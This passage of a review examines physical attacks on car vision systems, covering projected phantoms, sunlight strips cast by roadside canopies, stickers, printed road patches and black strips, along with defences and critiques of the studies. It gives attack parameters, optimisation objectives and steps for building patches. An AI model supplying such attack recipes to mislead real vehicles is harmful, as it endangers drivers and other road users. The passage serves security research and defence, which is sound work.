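Nassi and colleagues partly agree with Mobileye, writing that phantoms are not bugs and that no simple patch would remove them. They blame how companies train the models, which learn to find real objects but never to reject pictures of them. The two sides disagree about what a sign reader should do. Mobileye's answer is easier to defend for a device that only displays a speed limit than for a car that brakes by itself, and it does not explain why a sign projected onto a tree should count as a road sign.

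Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's internal configuration by switching on an experimental function that recognises stop signs. The researchers told Threatpost that this did not affect the steering into the oncoming lane or the braking for a phantom. They left the stop-sign demonstration out of the preprint because Tesla had not yet released the function.

The reply is plausible, since recognising stop signs is a different task from following lanes or braking for pedestrians. But the published accounts describe no comparison with an unmodified Tesla, which would have settled the question. The exchange also took place before the group reported the advertisement test on HW3, so it does not address that result. *Demo* does not specify whether the HW3 car ran Tesla's standard software.

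When the HW3 results came out in October 2020, Tesla gave the researchers a different answer, writing that Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over at any time. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, countered that many people do not use it that way, according to the Wired article.

The lane test gives some support to both the researchers' alarm and Ars Technica's disagreement with it. Ars Technica judged that the clip showed the system working as intended, because the driver noticed the error and corrected it. But that driver was taking part in an experiment and had reason to watch the road. Ars Technica also cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, and 6% thought it was acceptable to nap.

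### Old cars, closed roads and the missing retest

The evidence comes from one Tesla model with two generations of hardware and from one add-on camera. The tests that made the Tesla brake for a pedestrian or stop for a sign took place on closed roads. The known speeds in the driving tests were below 30 km/h. According to the Wired article, the projections worked at night, when they were visible. The researchers published a success rate for recognising stop signs, but the accounts of the steering, braking and stopping tests describe single demonstrations. These show that the reactions are possible but can't be used to estimate how often they would occur.

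The results also may not apply to cars with other sensors. Charlie Miller, then in charge of autonomous vehicle security at Cruise, told Wired that LiDAR would not have been susceptible to a picture on a billboard. The group had not tested a car with LiDAR. The Tesla had radar but braked anyway, which the researchers attribute to a "better safe than sorry" policy. They also proposed GhostBusters, a check on the camera image meant to reject phantoms.

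No published test appears to have repeated the projected lane or the projected pedestrian on a 2025 or 2026 road car, though some newer work comes close. *PaniCar* (2025) examines how flashing emergency lights disturb driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's, but those lights belong to real vehicles. In a painted-wall test that InsideEVs reported, a Tesla Model Y with HW3 failed to detect a wall across its path, and the driver had to brake on every attempt. In that test, the car missed a real obstacle rather than reacting to a false one.

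The closest recent test of false lanes used small research cars. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) let each car drive for five seconds, then projected false lane lines onto its track for another eight. The steering deviated strongly, while the frame rate and computing load barely changed.

The network in these cars has no separate lane detector. It turns each image directly into a target point to steer towards, so projected lines can mislead a system even if it never computes a left-hand boundary. The network is also far smaller than the image encoder in recent openpilot versions. The cars used a single camera, had no defences and drove at one to two metres per second, about walking pace.

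## Can sunlight and shadow draw false lane lines by day?

Projected lines fade in daylight, but a negative shadow gets its contrast from the sun. A team led from Clemson University in South Carolina used this effect to attack automated lane centring. The attacker puts up a two-slot canopy on private property next to a road, without touching the road or the car.

*Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Domeke and colleagues, 2024), the first of several versions of this work, reported simulations, tests on a miniature road and a driver study. The 2026 version, *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, adds a test with a real car and new trials of defences. Some important numbers differ between these two versions.

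### The claimed brightness bias

Shadows can break up a painted line in the camera image, so some lane-detection software tries to remove them first. The 2026 version describes a shaded image as a product of three things:

shaded image = A × L × R

*R* is the reflectance of the surface, *L* is the light that would fall on it without the shadow, and *A* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much the shadow dims each spot. Shadow removal estimates *A* and undoes the dimming.

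According to the researchers, such software relies too heavily on brightness to decide what is in shadow. It treats a bright strip inside a dark area as ordinary sunlit road and leaves it unchanged, so the strip reaches the lane detector with the brightness, sharp edges and shape of paint.

### Searching for a strip that fools three detectors

Four numbers describe a strip: its width, length, sideways distance from the painted line and angle to that line. The researchers used a genetic algorithm to find combinations that work. The algorithm scores a set of candidates, keeps the best half, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next set. They ran it against the lane detectors CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet.

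For each candidate, the program brightens a strip in an image of the road seen from above and converts the result to the driver's view. It then runs the detectors and calculates a fitness score:

f = 0.5 × mean(γ₁, γ₂, γ₃) + 0.5 × mean(δ₁, δ₂, δ₃)

Here γ is the share of the strip's pixels that a detector marks as lane line, and δ is 1 if that share passes a set threshold and 0 otherwise. If three detectors give shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the mean of γ is 0.53, the mean of δ is 0.67, and the score is 0.6. The δ term favours strips that fool several detectors over strips that fool one of them completely.

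All three detectors consistently accepted strips that were 6 to 36 centimetres wide, more than 10 metres long and less than 15 degrees off the direction of the real line. The strips that fooled HybridNets were mostly close to the centre line or the kerb. One strip that fooled all three detectors was 40 metres long and lay at 5.73 degrees to the real line. Over that length it would diverge from the real line by about four metres, slightly more than the 3.6-metre lane width in the earlier example.

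Most strips do not work, however. In a later test of 2,000 configurations with strong contrast, TwinLiteNet detected 403 strips (20%) as lane lines, CLRerNet 263 (13%) and HybridNets 211 (11%).

### How long the strip can be

The 2026 version calculates the length of the shadow from the position of the sun:

shadow length = h / tan(a) + c × cos(z − θ)

The canopy has length *c*, hangs at height *h* on a building and points in direction θ. The sun is at angle *a* above the horizon, in compass direction *z*. A 5-metre canopy on a 10-metre building, pointing in line with the sun, casts a shadow of 15 metres when the sun is at 45 degrees and about 62 metres when it is at 10 degrees.

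These lengths are for the whole shadow, measured from the foot of the building, and may not apply to the bright strip. The sun's rays are almost parallel, so a slot in a level canopy casts a strip of light on level ground that is only as long as the slot. In the example, the strip could not exceed 5 metres at either sun angle. A strip longer than its slot would require a tilted or upright panel.

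The formula also ignores the sun's width, about half a degree of sky, which blurs the edges of the strip by roughly one centimetre for every metre the light travels after the slot. With the sun at 10 degrees, light from a height of 10 metres travels 58 metres to the road, and the blur is about half a metre wide. A slot 12 centimetres wide would then produce a broad, faint band that receives less than a third of the direct sunlight even at its brightest. The 62-metre shadow is therefore a poor guide to the length of a convincing lane line.

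The researchers also used five years of sunlight data from five US cities to estimate how often the sun would be in a suitable position. They counted the daylight intervals with strong direct sun and a shadow of at least 25 metres. For a typical canopy direction, 2.22 to 4.14% of intervals qualified at a mounting height of 5 metres and 9.38 to 17.25% at 10 metres, depending on the city. Because the count uses the same shadow formula, it probably overstates how often a sharp strip of that length could appear.

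### Why one strip failed and two worked

The researchers next ran closed-loop tests of openpilot 0.9.5 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The possible accidents were missing a left turn, drifting into an oncoming car, and leaving the road on the right near a bus stop.

A single strip misled the software but did not cause an accident. In the left-turn test, openpilot placed the drivable space between the strip and the kerb. When the kerb curved left, the space widened in that direction and the car made the turn correctly. In the other two tests, the car returned to the real lane once it had passed the strip.

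The researchers then added a second strip parallel to the first, and the car followed the space between the two. The midpoint formula for lane centring helps explain the difference. One false boundary shifts the centre by only half its error, but if both boundaries are wrong by a metre in the same direction, the centre shifts by the full metre and the calculation uses neither real line.

This explanation fits the older design of lane centring better than it fits openpilot 0.9.5, the version tested. That version dates from 2023, two years after openpilot began to steer without lane lines. The simulated accidents suggest that bright strips can also mislead a system that plans its path directly from the image.

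MohajerAnsari and colleagues report results for seven strip lengths at five speeds between 10 and 60 miles per hour (16 and 97 km/h). The table shows the number of speeds at which each attack succeeded.

| Strip length | Missed turn | Oncoming lane | Off the road | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 20 m | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 33% |
| 30 m | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 53% |
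| 40 m | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% |
| 50 m | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 73% |
| 60 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 87% |
| 70 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 93% |

The length of the strips mattered more than the car's speed, but speed also had an effect. At 60 miles per hour, the car entered the oncoming lane only when the strips were at least 60 metres long. A car at that speed passes a 30-metre strip in 1.1 seconds, which leaves little time for the steering error to build up. At 10 miles per hour, the car never went off the right side of the road. The driver had between 0.42 and 2.23 seconds to react in the examples for which the 2024 version gives times, all at 35 or 60 miles per hour.

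The 2026 version reports the same 93% average, but for strips of 35 metres instead of 70. Its results for 25, 30 and 35 metres largely match the 2024 results for 50, 60 and 70, which suggests that only the lengths changed. This leaves the necessary length uncertain by a factor of two, which matters because strips of 30 to 40 metres succeed in only 53 to 60% of tests in the 2024 table.

### The miniature road and the Honda Civic

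For a physical test, the researchers built a model road 45 centimetres wide and 165 centimetres long to represent 50 metres of real road. They used a magnet to move a Comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot in a car, along the model by hand. The software first detected the real lines, then mistook the two bright strips for the lane lines.

With the strips lit at 40 lux, the error began 63.5 centimetres from the starting point, and at 757 lux it began after 10.16 centimetres. Brighter strips misled openpilot sooner, as the brightness explanation predicts. The researchers describe openpilot as driving into the other lane, but the device could not steer itself, so this was not a closed-loop test. The scale model also shrinks length about 30 times but width only 8 times, so a strip at 5 degrees on the model corresponds to one at about 1.3 degrees on a full-size road.

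The field test used a 2022 Honda Civic with a Comma 3X and the same openpilot version. In a closed area, the researchers marked two 20-metre lines and, at 10 a.m., cast two strips of sunlight between and beyond them. The system detected the real lines, then one strip, then the other. It steered the car between the strips and into cardboard barriers.

This is the strongest evidence for the attack, because real sunlight changed the course of a real car. But the painted lines were only 1.6 metres apart, less than half the width of the 3.6-metre lane. A Civic of that year is about 1.8 metres wide, so it could not fit between them. Openpilot may rely less on real lines that form such an implausible lane.

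The researchers put the length of the strips at about 18.5 metres, although the canopy was 12.5 metres long. If the canopy was level, 18.5 metres is probably the length of the whole shadow. They tested one older version of openpilot at one site, so the test can't show how often the attack would work on an ordinary street or in another make of car.

None of these tests used LiDAR or a stored map to check the lane the camera detected. The researchers expect HD maps to make accidents less likely in cars at Level 3 and above.

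### Would a driver notice?

In the driver study, 60 licensed drivers watched recorded drives from CARLA. The researchers told them the study was about weather conditions in a video game and asked them to press the space bar whenever something seemed wrong. Participants missed the strips in 80% of cases on a clear day and 85% on a wet, overcast one.

In clear weather with no strips, the corresponding figure was 86%. The paper defines this rate confusingly, but the figure most likely means that 86% of these control viewings drew no response. If so, viewers pressed the bar 14% of the time when nothing was wrong and 20% of the time when the strips were there. The strips made little difference, either because people did not notice them or because they did not think a patch of light was worth reporting.

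The abstracts of both versions give a figure of 83.6%, which the 2026 version describes as the share of participants who failed to detect the strips. The average of the two attack conditions is 82.5%. Including the control's 86% raises the average to 83.7%, so the 83.6% probably includes control viewings, which had no strips to detect.

Another problem with the overcast condition is that a negative shadow needs direct sunlight, and the researchers counted cloudy periods as unsuitable in their own weather analysis. The higher of the two miss rates therefore comes from a scene that could hardly occur outside a simulator.

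The videos also left out the strongest warning a driver would get, which is the car turning towards the kerb. A driver in a real car who overlooked the strips might still feel that turn. In the videos, CARLA's built-in driving function, which does not need a camera to find the lane, controlled the car in its cautious mode on an empty road. Participants therefore judged whether the road looked odd from a car that drove normally. They were also young (88% were under 28), and half had never used an autonomous vehicle.

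### Is shadow removal really the cause?

In the 2026 version, the researchers tested the cause of the error by reducing the contrast between the road and the strips that had fooled each detector, without changing the strips' shape or position. The false line disappeared in 99.3% of cases for TwinLiteNet, 99.1% for HybridNets and 84.4% for CLRerNet. When they made the same change to a different patch of road, it disappeared in only 18.1%, 4.3% and 1.5% of cases, respectively.

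This shows that the detectors respond to the strip's contrast. The researchers acknowledge that it does not prove shadow removal is the cause. A detector would also lose a painted line if someone reduced the paint's contrast. The simpler explanation is that these networks have learned to recognise long, thin, bright shapes on a darker road, such as a strip of sunlight.

The genetic search does not settle the question either. The published algorithm brightens the pixels inside the strip but does not darken the road around it. To isolate the cause, the researchers would need to run the same detector with and without shadow removal, or compare a strip in a shadow with an equally bright one on an evenly lit road.

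The choice of defence depends on why the software mistakes the strip for a lane line. A manufacturer could replace a faulty shadow-removal step, but if the strip simply looks like paint, the software needs other information to reject it.

### What the defence trials found

The defence trials fit the simpler explanation. The researchers tried four common image-processing defences: reducing the number of brightness levels, adding random noise, blurring and JPEG compression. These can destroy the fine patterns of some computed attacks, but they gave only limited protection against negative shadows, which are as large and plain as real lane lines.

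Tracking lane lines over time worked better. A Kalman filter predicts where each line should appear from its position in earlier frames, then gives less weight to a new measurement that falls far from the prediction. The filter kept the software from accepting 58.5 to 68.0% of the false lanes. Stricter tracking might stop more of the rest, but it could also make a car slow to respond when a real lane shifts at roadworks.

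MohajerAnsari and colleagues had earlier proposed a filter that evens out brightness and removes suspicious bright spots. It stopped the attack in 74% of cases for CLRerNet, 87% for TwinLiteNet and 100% for HybridNets. The group tested it on simulated images from its own experiments, and the 2026 version does not list the filter among its contributions. Such a filter has to use the surroundings to tell sunlight from paint, and a mistake could erase a real line.

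### Ordinary shadows, tyre marks and repairs

Misleading lines also appear on roads without an attacker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14 such effects in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, including tyre marks, cracks, repair seams and reflections on wet roads. In one effect, which closely resembles a negative shadow, sunlight passing between the bars of a railing can leave bright lines on the road that look like lane markings.

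Their benchmark, LanEvil++, contains 90,292 simulated images. The researchers trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean images and compared their results on matching scenes with and without each effect. Accuracy is the share of points on the real lines that a detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position. The F1 score also penalises false lines. The table gives the average loss in percentage points across the seven detectors.

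| Effect | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage, including tyre marks and repairs | 2.59 | 3.92 |
| People and vehicles blocking the view | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Shadows | 7.20 | 12.80 |
| Reflections | 6.95 | 13.39 |

Shadows reduced accuracy the most, and Zhang and colleagues call them the most disruptive effect, but reflections lowered the F1 score slightly more. The original benchmark, *LanEvil* (2024), found a similar accuracy loss of 7.39 points from shadows. Neither figure measures the effect of bright strips alone, because the shadow category also includes the dark shadows of fences, wires and street lamps.

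The mildest effects reduced accuracy by 2.51 points on average, and the most severe reduced it by 19.07. The sun, the weather and road repairs determine where natural effects fall, but an attacker can create two parallel strips that lead towards a hazard. An average over natural scenes is therefore a poor guide to the worst case an attacker could arrange.

Small average losses can still have serious consequences. Road damage had done the least harm to the separate lane detectors, but when Zhang and colleagues ran openpilot in CARLA with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour (72 km/h), it made the car drift more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds in 92.31% of frames. In one scene, tyre marks led the car into a wall. Zhang and colleagues also tested LMDrive, a driving system built on a model trained on images and language. Its rate of drifting this far was 77.5% with the effects and 11.25% without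 them, and the shadow of a railing led one car to crash at the roadside.

A small robot with a conventional lane detector completed 32 of 40 runs on a tabletop road under normal conditions, but only 9 of 40 with artificial shadows or road damage. The robot moved at 0.2 metres per second and chose among three steering commands every half second, so the crash rate does not apply to a full-size car. The researchers found that shadows had partly hidden the real lane edges, which is different from causing the detector to accept a false line.

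The simulated images also differ from real ones. A detector trained on TuSimple, a collection of real highway images, had an F1 score of 96.77% on that collection but 48.34% on the LanEvil++ test images. Some of that gap comes from the misleading effects and some from the simulation. The drop in score between matching simulated scenes with and without the effects is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

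Better training can recover some of the loss. Zhang and colleagues cut out image regions where a detector's attention did not match the real lanes and mixed them into its training images. This raised accuracy under the misleading effects by 4.23 points on average for two detectors, compared with 1.24 points for other training methods. The method might also help against negative shadows, since it teaches a detector to ignore misleading patterns from any source, but they did not test it against strips deliberately arranged to look like a lane.

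## How do attacks with paint, stickers and road patches compare?

Paint, stickers and printed patches stay on the road in any light, unlike projected lines and strips of sunlight. Three designs published between 2019 and 2021 use such markings, all against systems that are now outdated. A Tesla running 2018 software mistook small white stickers for a lane line. A printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair targeted openpilot before it stopped steering by lane lines. Plain black strips misled two early driving networks in a simulator.

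### Small stickers that a Tesla read as a lane line

In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) searched for the faintest marking that a Tesla Model S would still detect as a lane line. Several of them worked at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent.

The researchers call the attack black-box because they did not know how Tesla's network worked internally. But they reverse-engineered the car's firmware until they could replace the camera image that entered the lane detector and read the lane image that came out. An attacker who could only watch the car from outside would know much less.

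This access let a program test markings without touching a road. The program described each marking by its length, width, position, angle and added brightness, drew it into a camera image in the correct perspective, and ran Tesla's detector on the result. It then scored the marking *x*:

S(x) = visibility of the detected lane / visibility of the marking

The score is the sum of the false lane's pixel values in the detector's output, divided by the total brightness that the marking added to the camera image. A high score means a faint marking produced a strong false lane.

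Of the five search methods the researchers tried, particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found so far, worked best. The researchers used five camera images in which the detector had reported no lane on the chosen side, and the search found a marking that made it report one in every image. The best markings were long and thin, averaging 93 by 2 centimetres. Their scores ranged from 108 on dirty, bright ground to 579 on clean ground. Markings at a steep angle to the direction of travel scored lower. On the left side, the average score fell from 466 for straight markings to 268 at 30 degrees.

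The team then put white stickers one centimetre wide on real ground. The detector reported a lane while the car was between 15 and 3 metres away, in both bright and dark surroundings.

The researchers ran the steering test at a crossroads, where the painted lines stop. Before the crossing, the car correctly detected the centre line on its left. It then misidentified the stickers as the left boundary of its lane and the real centre line as the right boundary. With both boundaries shifted to the left, Autopilot steered 5.1 metres off course and continued in the oncoming lane at an average speed above 40 km/h.

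The test shows that tiny markings could change the course of a commercial car, but the researchers do not report how many times they ran it. Sato and colleagues also object that the stickers worked on a stretch without lane lines, where lane centring is not designed to operate.

Jing and colleagues write that the car moved the 5.1 metres in 0.918 seconds, too quickly for a driver to react, but that time is hard to believe. Starting from a straight course, the car would need a steady sideways acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can provide. The swerve must have lasted longer, so a driver may have had more time to react than the paper suggests.

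Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour in auto-steer mode and stressed that the driver should still pay full attention. It did not mention a plan to fix the problem.

### A dirty patch across the lane

Sato and colleagues wanted to mislead lane centring on roads where the real lines were intact. Their patch is 5.4 metres wide and usually 24 to 36 metres long, and it looks like a road repair with pale dirt on it. The dirt is the computed pattern, which contains only shades of grey and stays darker than lane paint. Where the patch covers a real lane line, the researchers redraw the line on top so that a driver still sees the correct lane.

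The obvious target for the optimisation would be the steering angle. However, the usual optimisation methods need to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the target, and openpilot's steering controller does not allow that calculation. The researchers therefore targeted the planned path, one step before the controller. In simplified form, the program solves

maximise over the patch: sum of slopes of the planned path − λ × brightness of the dirt

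The program measures the path's slope towards the side where the attacker wants the car to go, and adds up the slopes at many points in all the frames. Steeper slopes bend the path and make the controller steer. A larger λ makes the dirt fainter.

### Why the patch must account for the car's movement

The car's drift changes the camera's view, so the slopes in later frames depend on the patch's effect in earlier ones. A pattern designed for a car in the middle of the lane may stop working once the car has drifted, or may even steer it back.

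The program therefore simulates the drive while it designs the patch:

1. It converts a recorded camera frame into a view from above and places the patch at a fixed spot on the road.
2. It converts the picture back to the driver's view and runs openpilot's lane detector and controller on it.
3. It uses a simple model of the car's motion to turn the requested steering into a new position and heading.
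4. It shifts and rotates the next recorded frame to match that position, and repeats the process.

After each simulated drive, the program adjusts the patch to increase the total slope and runs the simulation again. The method needs only one ordinary recording of the road because the program creates the displaced views itself.

Sato and colleagues tested the patches on openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. They simulated one attack to the left and one to the right in each of 40 ten-second clips from real drives, for a total of 80 scenarios. The car left its lane in 97.5% to 100% of them, depending on how faint the dirt was. This took about 0.9 seconds on average, well within the 2.5-second reaction time.

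The researchers also compared the method with two simpler attacks. One was a patch optimised by expectation over transformation, using random shifts and rotations of a single frame, and the other was a straight white line ten centimetres wide. For each scenario, they tried the line between every combination of regularly spaced end points and counted the best result. The table shows how often each attack succeeded for different lengths of the area it could use.

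| Attack | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch designed with simulated driving | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| Patch designed on a single frame | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| Drawn white line | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

The two patches used the same objective, so the gap between their results shows how much the simulated driving contributed. The simulation also makes the attack tolerant of errors in the car's predicted position. The patch still worked in at least 95% of cases when those errors averaged a metre.

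### What the patch did outside the computer

The researchers built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed openpilot's camera device at it to test whether the pattern still worked when printed. The requested steering angle was 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch and 24.5 degrees to the left with it, close to the 23.4 degrees that the program had predicted. The angle stayed between 20 and 24 degrees under 12 lighting conditions, from 15 to 1,210 lux. Because the camera did not move, the test does not show whether a car would have gone off course.

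In a driving simulator, a 70-metre patch made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. The researchers also drove a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot at about 45 km/h past cardboard boxes beside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and none of the ten without it.

In the Camry test, however, the researchers fed false lane data from the simulator directly into openpilot instead of putting a patch on the road, because they had no private test site and did not want to block the road. The test shows that a real car follows corrupted lane data into an obstacle, but not that a printed patch would corrupt the data while the car is moving, as the paper acknowledges.

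In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% said the most visible version of the patch would make them take over the driving. The two fainter versions worried people no more than a clean repair did.

The patch is less effective against a car whose software the attacker has not studied. The researchers designed patches for three versions of openpilot's lane detector. Each patch worked at least 90% of the time on the version it was designed for, but the average success rate on the other versions was 63%.

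### Black strips against end-to-end models

The third design uses plain black lines on the road instead of a computed texture. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and Gill, 2019) described how these lines could mislead networks that turn camera images directly into steering. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) extended the work later that year. Both papers report simulations only.

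The targets were two networks supplied with an early version of the CARLA simulator, one trained to imitate human drivers and the other trained by trial and error. The attack does not use the networks' internal workings. A program places one or two strips on the simulated road, records how the car steers as it drives over them, and then tries another arrangement. An attacker would still need a copy of the driving system to run hundreds of trials.

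Each run took 20 to 40 seconds, and testing a full grid of arrangements for two independent strips would have required 12,960 runs. The researchers therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which statistically estimates how well untested arrangements would work and tries the most promising ones.

The choice of objective had a large effect. The obvious one is the sum of the steering angles, but a car that swerves left and then recovers to the right can end up with a sum near zero. On a straight road, only 1% of the runs under this objective put the car in the opposite lane. The best objective compares each frame with a drive without strips:

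maximise over the strips: Σ | steering angle with strips − steering angle without strips |

With this objective, the car entered the opposite lane in 77% of runs on a straight road and in nearly all runs on a left-hand bend. On a right-hand bend, it collided with something in 95% of runs. These figures come from 600 runs in which the program was already concentrating on arrangements that worked, so they do not measure the chance that a randomly placed strip would cause a crash.

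To see why the strips worked on a right-hand bend, the researchers traced the strongest responses inside the imitation network back to the camera image. Without strips, the network mainly followed the double yellow line and steered right. With them, it responded mostly to the strips and steered left, and its responses resembled those on an ordinary left-hand bend. The researchers suspect that the network treated the strips as a kerb. If so, a false marking can mislead a system that does not detect lane lines as a separate step.

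They also tried to make the car take a particular wrong turn at a junction without any collision or traffic violation, which was much harder. The success rate was 26% at best, for making a car that should turn right go straight, and zero for making a car that should go straight turn left.

### Which lane detectors are easiest to mislead?

Takami Sato and Qi Alfred Chen, two members of the road-patch team, later compared four kinds of lane detector in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. They connected one published detector of each kind to openpilot's steering controller and simulated attacks meant to steer the car left and right on 20 highway drives. An attack succeeded if the car moved more than 0.735 metres in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds.

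| Detector | Type | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Anchor-based | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| SCNN | Segmentation | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| UltraFast | Row-based | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | Curve-fitting | 48% | 25% | 30% |

A drawn line is easier to deploy than a patch. The attacker does not need to know the detector's internals, and one stripe of paint replaces a printed surface that can cover almost 200 square metres. In this comparison, the line was less effective than the white-box patch against SCNN and PolyLaneNet but more effective against LaneATT and UltraFast. It was more effective than the black-box patch against all four. Against openpilot's own detector, the line was clearly less effective than a patch, and Sato and Chen write that this matches their experience with drawn lines.

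A patch can alter the whole road surface between the real lines, while a drawn line only adds one more candidate for the detector to accept or reject. This may explain the patch's advantage against openpilot, whose detector also used information from earlier frames. The four detectors in the comparison processed each frame separately. LaneATT starts from preset straight lines, which may make it especially likely to accept another straight line, though Sato and Chen stress that they tested only one detector of this type.

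The percentages are somewhat uncertain because the detectors were trained on one set of highway images and tested on another. Even without an attack, three of them strayed more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's course in 20% to 30% of cases. PolyLaneNet did so in only 5%, probably partly because it tends to predict straight lines and the highways were mostly straight.

Standard accuracy scores did not predict these results. LaneATT had the highest accuracy under the drawn-line attack on still images, yet it was the easiest to steer off course. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, repeated the white-box comparison on 100 one-second scenarios and measured the largest sideways drift in each. The average ranged from 0.38 metres for PolyLaneNet to 0.72 metres for LaneATT. Without an attack, it was about 0.2 metres for every detector.

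The 2022 paper reports a strong negative correlation between accuracy and drift in normal driving, which means that higher accuracy went with less drift, as an engineer would want. This doesn't support the paper's suggestion that better accuracy may have made driving worse. The useful finding is that the correlation almost disappeared under attack.

### Patches against newer driving models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 test attacks on more complete driving systems than earlier studies did. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three open-source systems that had competed in a CARLA driving contest. They placed patches on surfaces in the simulated scene, and they knew the internals of the image model but not of the software around it.

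Patches designed to stop the car often worked across systems, but those designed to steer it had to be tailored to each one because misleading the model was not enough. Two of the three systems compare the model's planned path with the next satellite-positioning target on the route. If the two directions differ too much, the car steers towards the target instead, which can defeat a patch even when it has completely misled the camera model.

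*Off the Rails* (2026) tests patches on planners that generate several possible paths and score them. On one representative recorded drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions, and the planned path never left the road or entered a lane in the wrong direction. Sato and colleagues, by contrast, produced lane departures. Planners that score several paths may still be vulnerable to steering attacks, because the type of failure also depends on what the attacker optimises.

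Other new systems build a local map of lanes and road edges as the car drives, a process called online map construction. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that these models tend to predict symmetrical roads. At a fork, an attack can make them replace the diverging edge with a straight one that mirrors the opposite side. According to *TwinIR* (2026), an attack on one edge can fail because an undisturbed edge preserves the shape of the road. Similarly, in the negative-shadow tests, two strips caused an accident but one did not.

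Work on openpilot has continued. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) examines patches on the road or on the car ahead, using openpilot 0.9.7 in a simulator. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a physical test in which changing patches, shown on a phone screen rather than on the road, steered a vehicle left, straight on and right. None of these patch studies reports a printed road patch steering a full-size car that runs a current end-to-end model.

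### Light and material compared

| | Projected light | Negative shadow | Paint, stickers or patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | While the projector is on | While the sun is in the right position | Until it wears off or someone removes it |
| What remains | Nothing on the road | A canopy beside the road | The material itself |
| Daylight | Usually too faint on asphalt | Needs direct sun | Works |
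| What a driver may see | A bright line at night | A patch of sunlight | A thin mark, a normal line or a dirty repair |
| Which cars it reaches | Those that pass while it is on | Those that pass at the right time | All that pass |

Physical markings have their clearest advantage over projected light in daylight. Lovisotto and colleagues' projection onto a stop sign rarely worked at 600 lux, while the printed road patch still worked at 1,210 lux. Sato and colleagues compare that level to a cloudy midday. Full sun is more than ten times as bright, and the test did not cover it.

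Jing and colleagues also argue that a driver would easily notice projected lines, while their stickers were hard to see. A sticker one centimetre wide is hard to see, but a false line of normal width is as visible as a projected one. It may attract less attention only because drivers expect to see paint on a road.

Light gives the attacker more control over who is affected. The attacker can turn on a projector for one car and then turn it off, while a painted line stays on the road for every driver until someone removes it. This makes paint more dangerous to the public but also easier to discover, because any passing driver may report it and investigators can examine it. Every car also drives over a computed patch, but the patch may affect only cars with software similar to the system the attacker studied.

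Sato and colleagues cite a California vandalism law against marking traffic lanes. Light does no damage, so such a law may not cover it. But deliberately misleading traffic could break road-safety laws, and an attacker who caused a crash could face much more serious charges.

### A painted false line is a real marking

A defence against projected light can look for signs that a line isn't painted. For example, a projected line may fall across a kerb or a passing car, or vanish when the projector moves. These checks, and any sensor that tests for paint, would accept a line the attacker has painted, because it lies flat on the road, keeps its place from every viewpoint and reflects light as paint does.

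The software therefore has to check whether a marking is plausible. Jing and colleagues suggest rejecting lines that are much smaller than normal or that turn too sharply. A width check should catch their one-centimetre stickers, since a typical lane line is about ten centimetres wide, but it would not catch the full-width lines that Sato and Chen tested. To reject those, the car would need other evidence, such as the road edge, the movement of other traffic or a stored map.

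The dirty patch needs a different check. It is a real object, but it contains no false line, and copies of the true lines remain in the correct places. The false lane exists only in the detector's output, so an independent lane detector might still find the right one. Sato and colleagues tried five common ways of filtering the image, including blurring and JPEG compression. At settings mild enough to leave normal driving unaffected, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

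Rules about which markings are plausible also have to allow for roadworks, where crews paint temporary lines that cut across the old ones and do not appear on a stored map. The paint itself does not show whether a road crew or an attacker put it there.

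## Can projected light hide or change signs and obstacles?

Nassi and colleagues added pedestrians and signs to a scene by projecting them in front of commercial cars. Projected light can also make software overlook a real stop sign or car. A plain picture is rarely enough for this, because the real object stays visible and a projector cannot darken it. The attacker has to compute a pattern that, once mixed with the object's own colours, stops the network from recognising the object.

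Lovisotto and colleagues made the most detailed study of a projected-light attack, which they call SLAP (short-lived adversarial perturbations). In their scenario, the attacker aims a projector at a stop sign while a chosen car approaches, then turns the projector off.

### Predicting the colours on the sign

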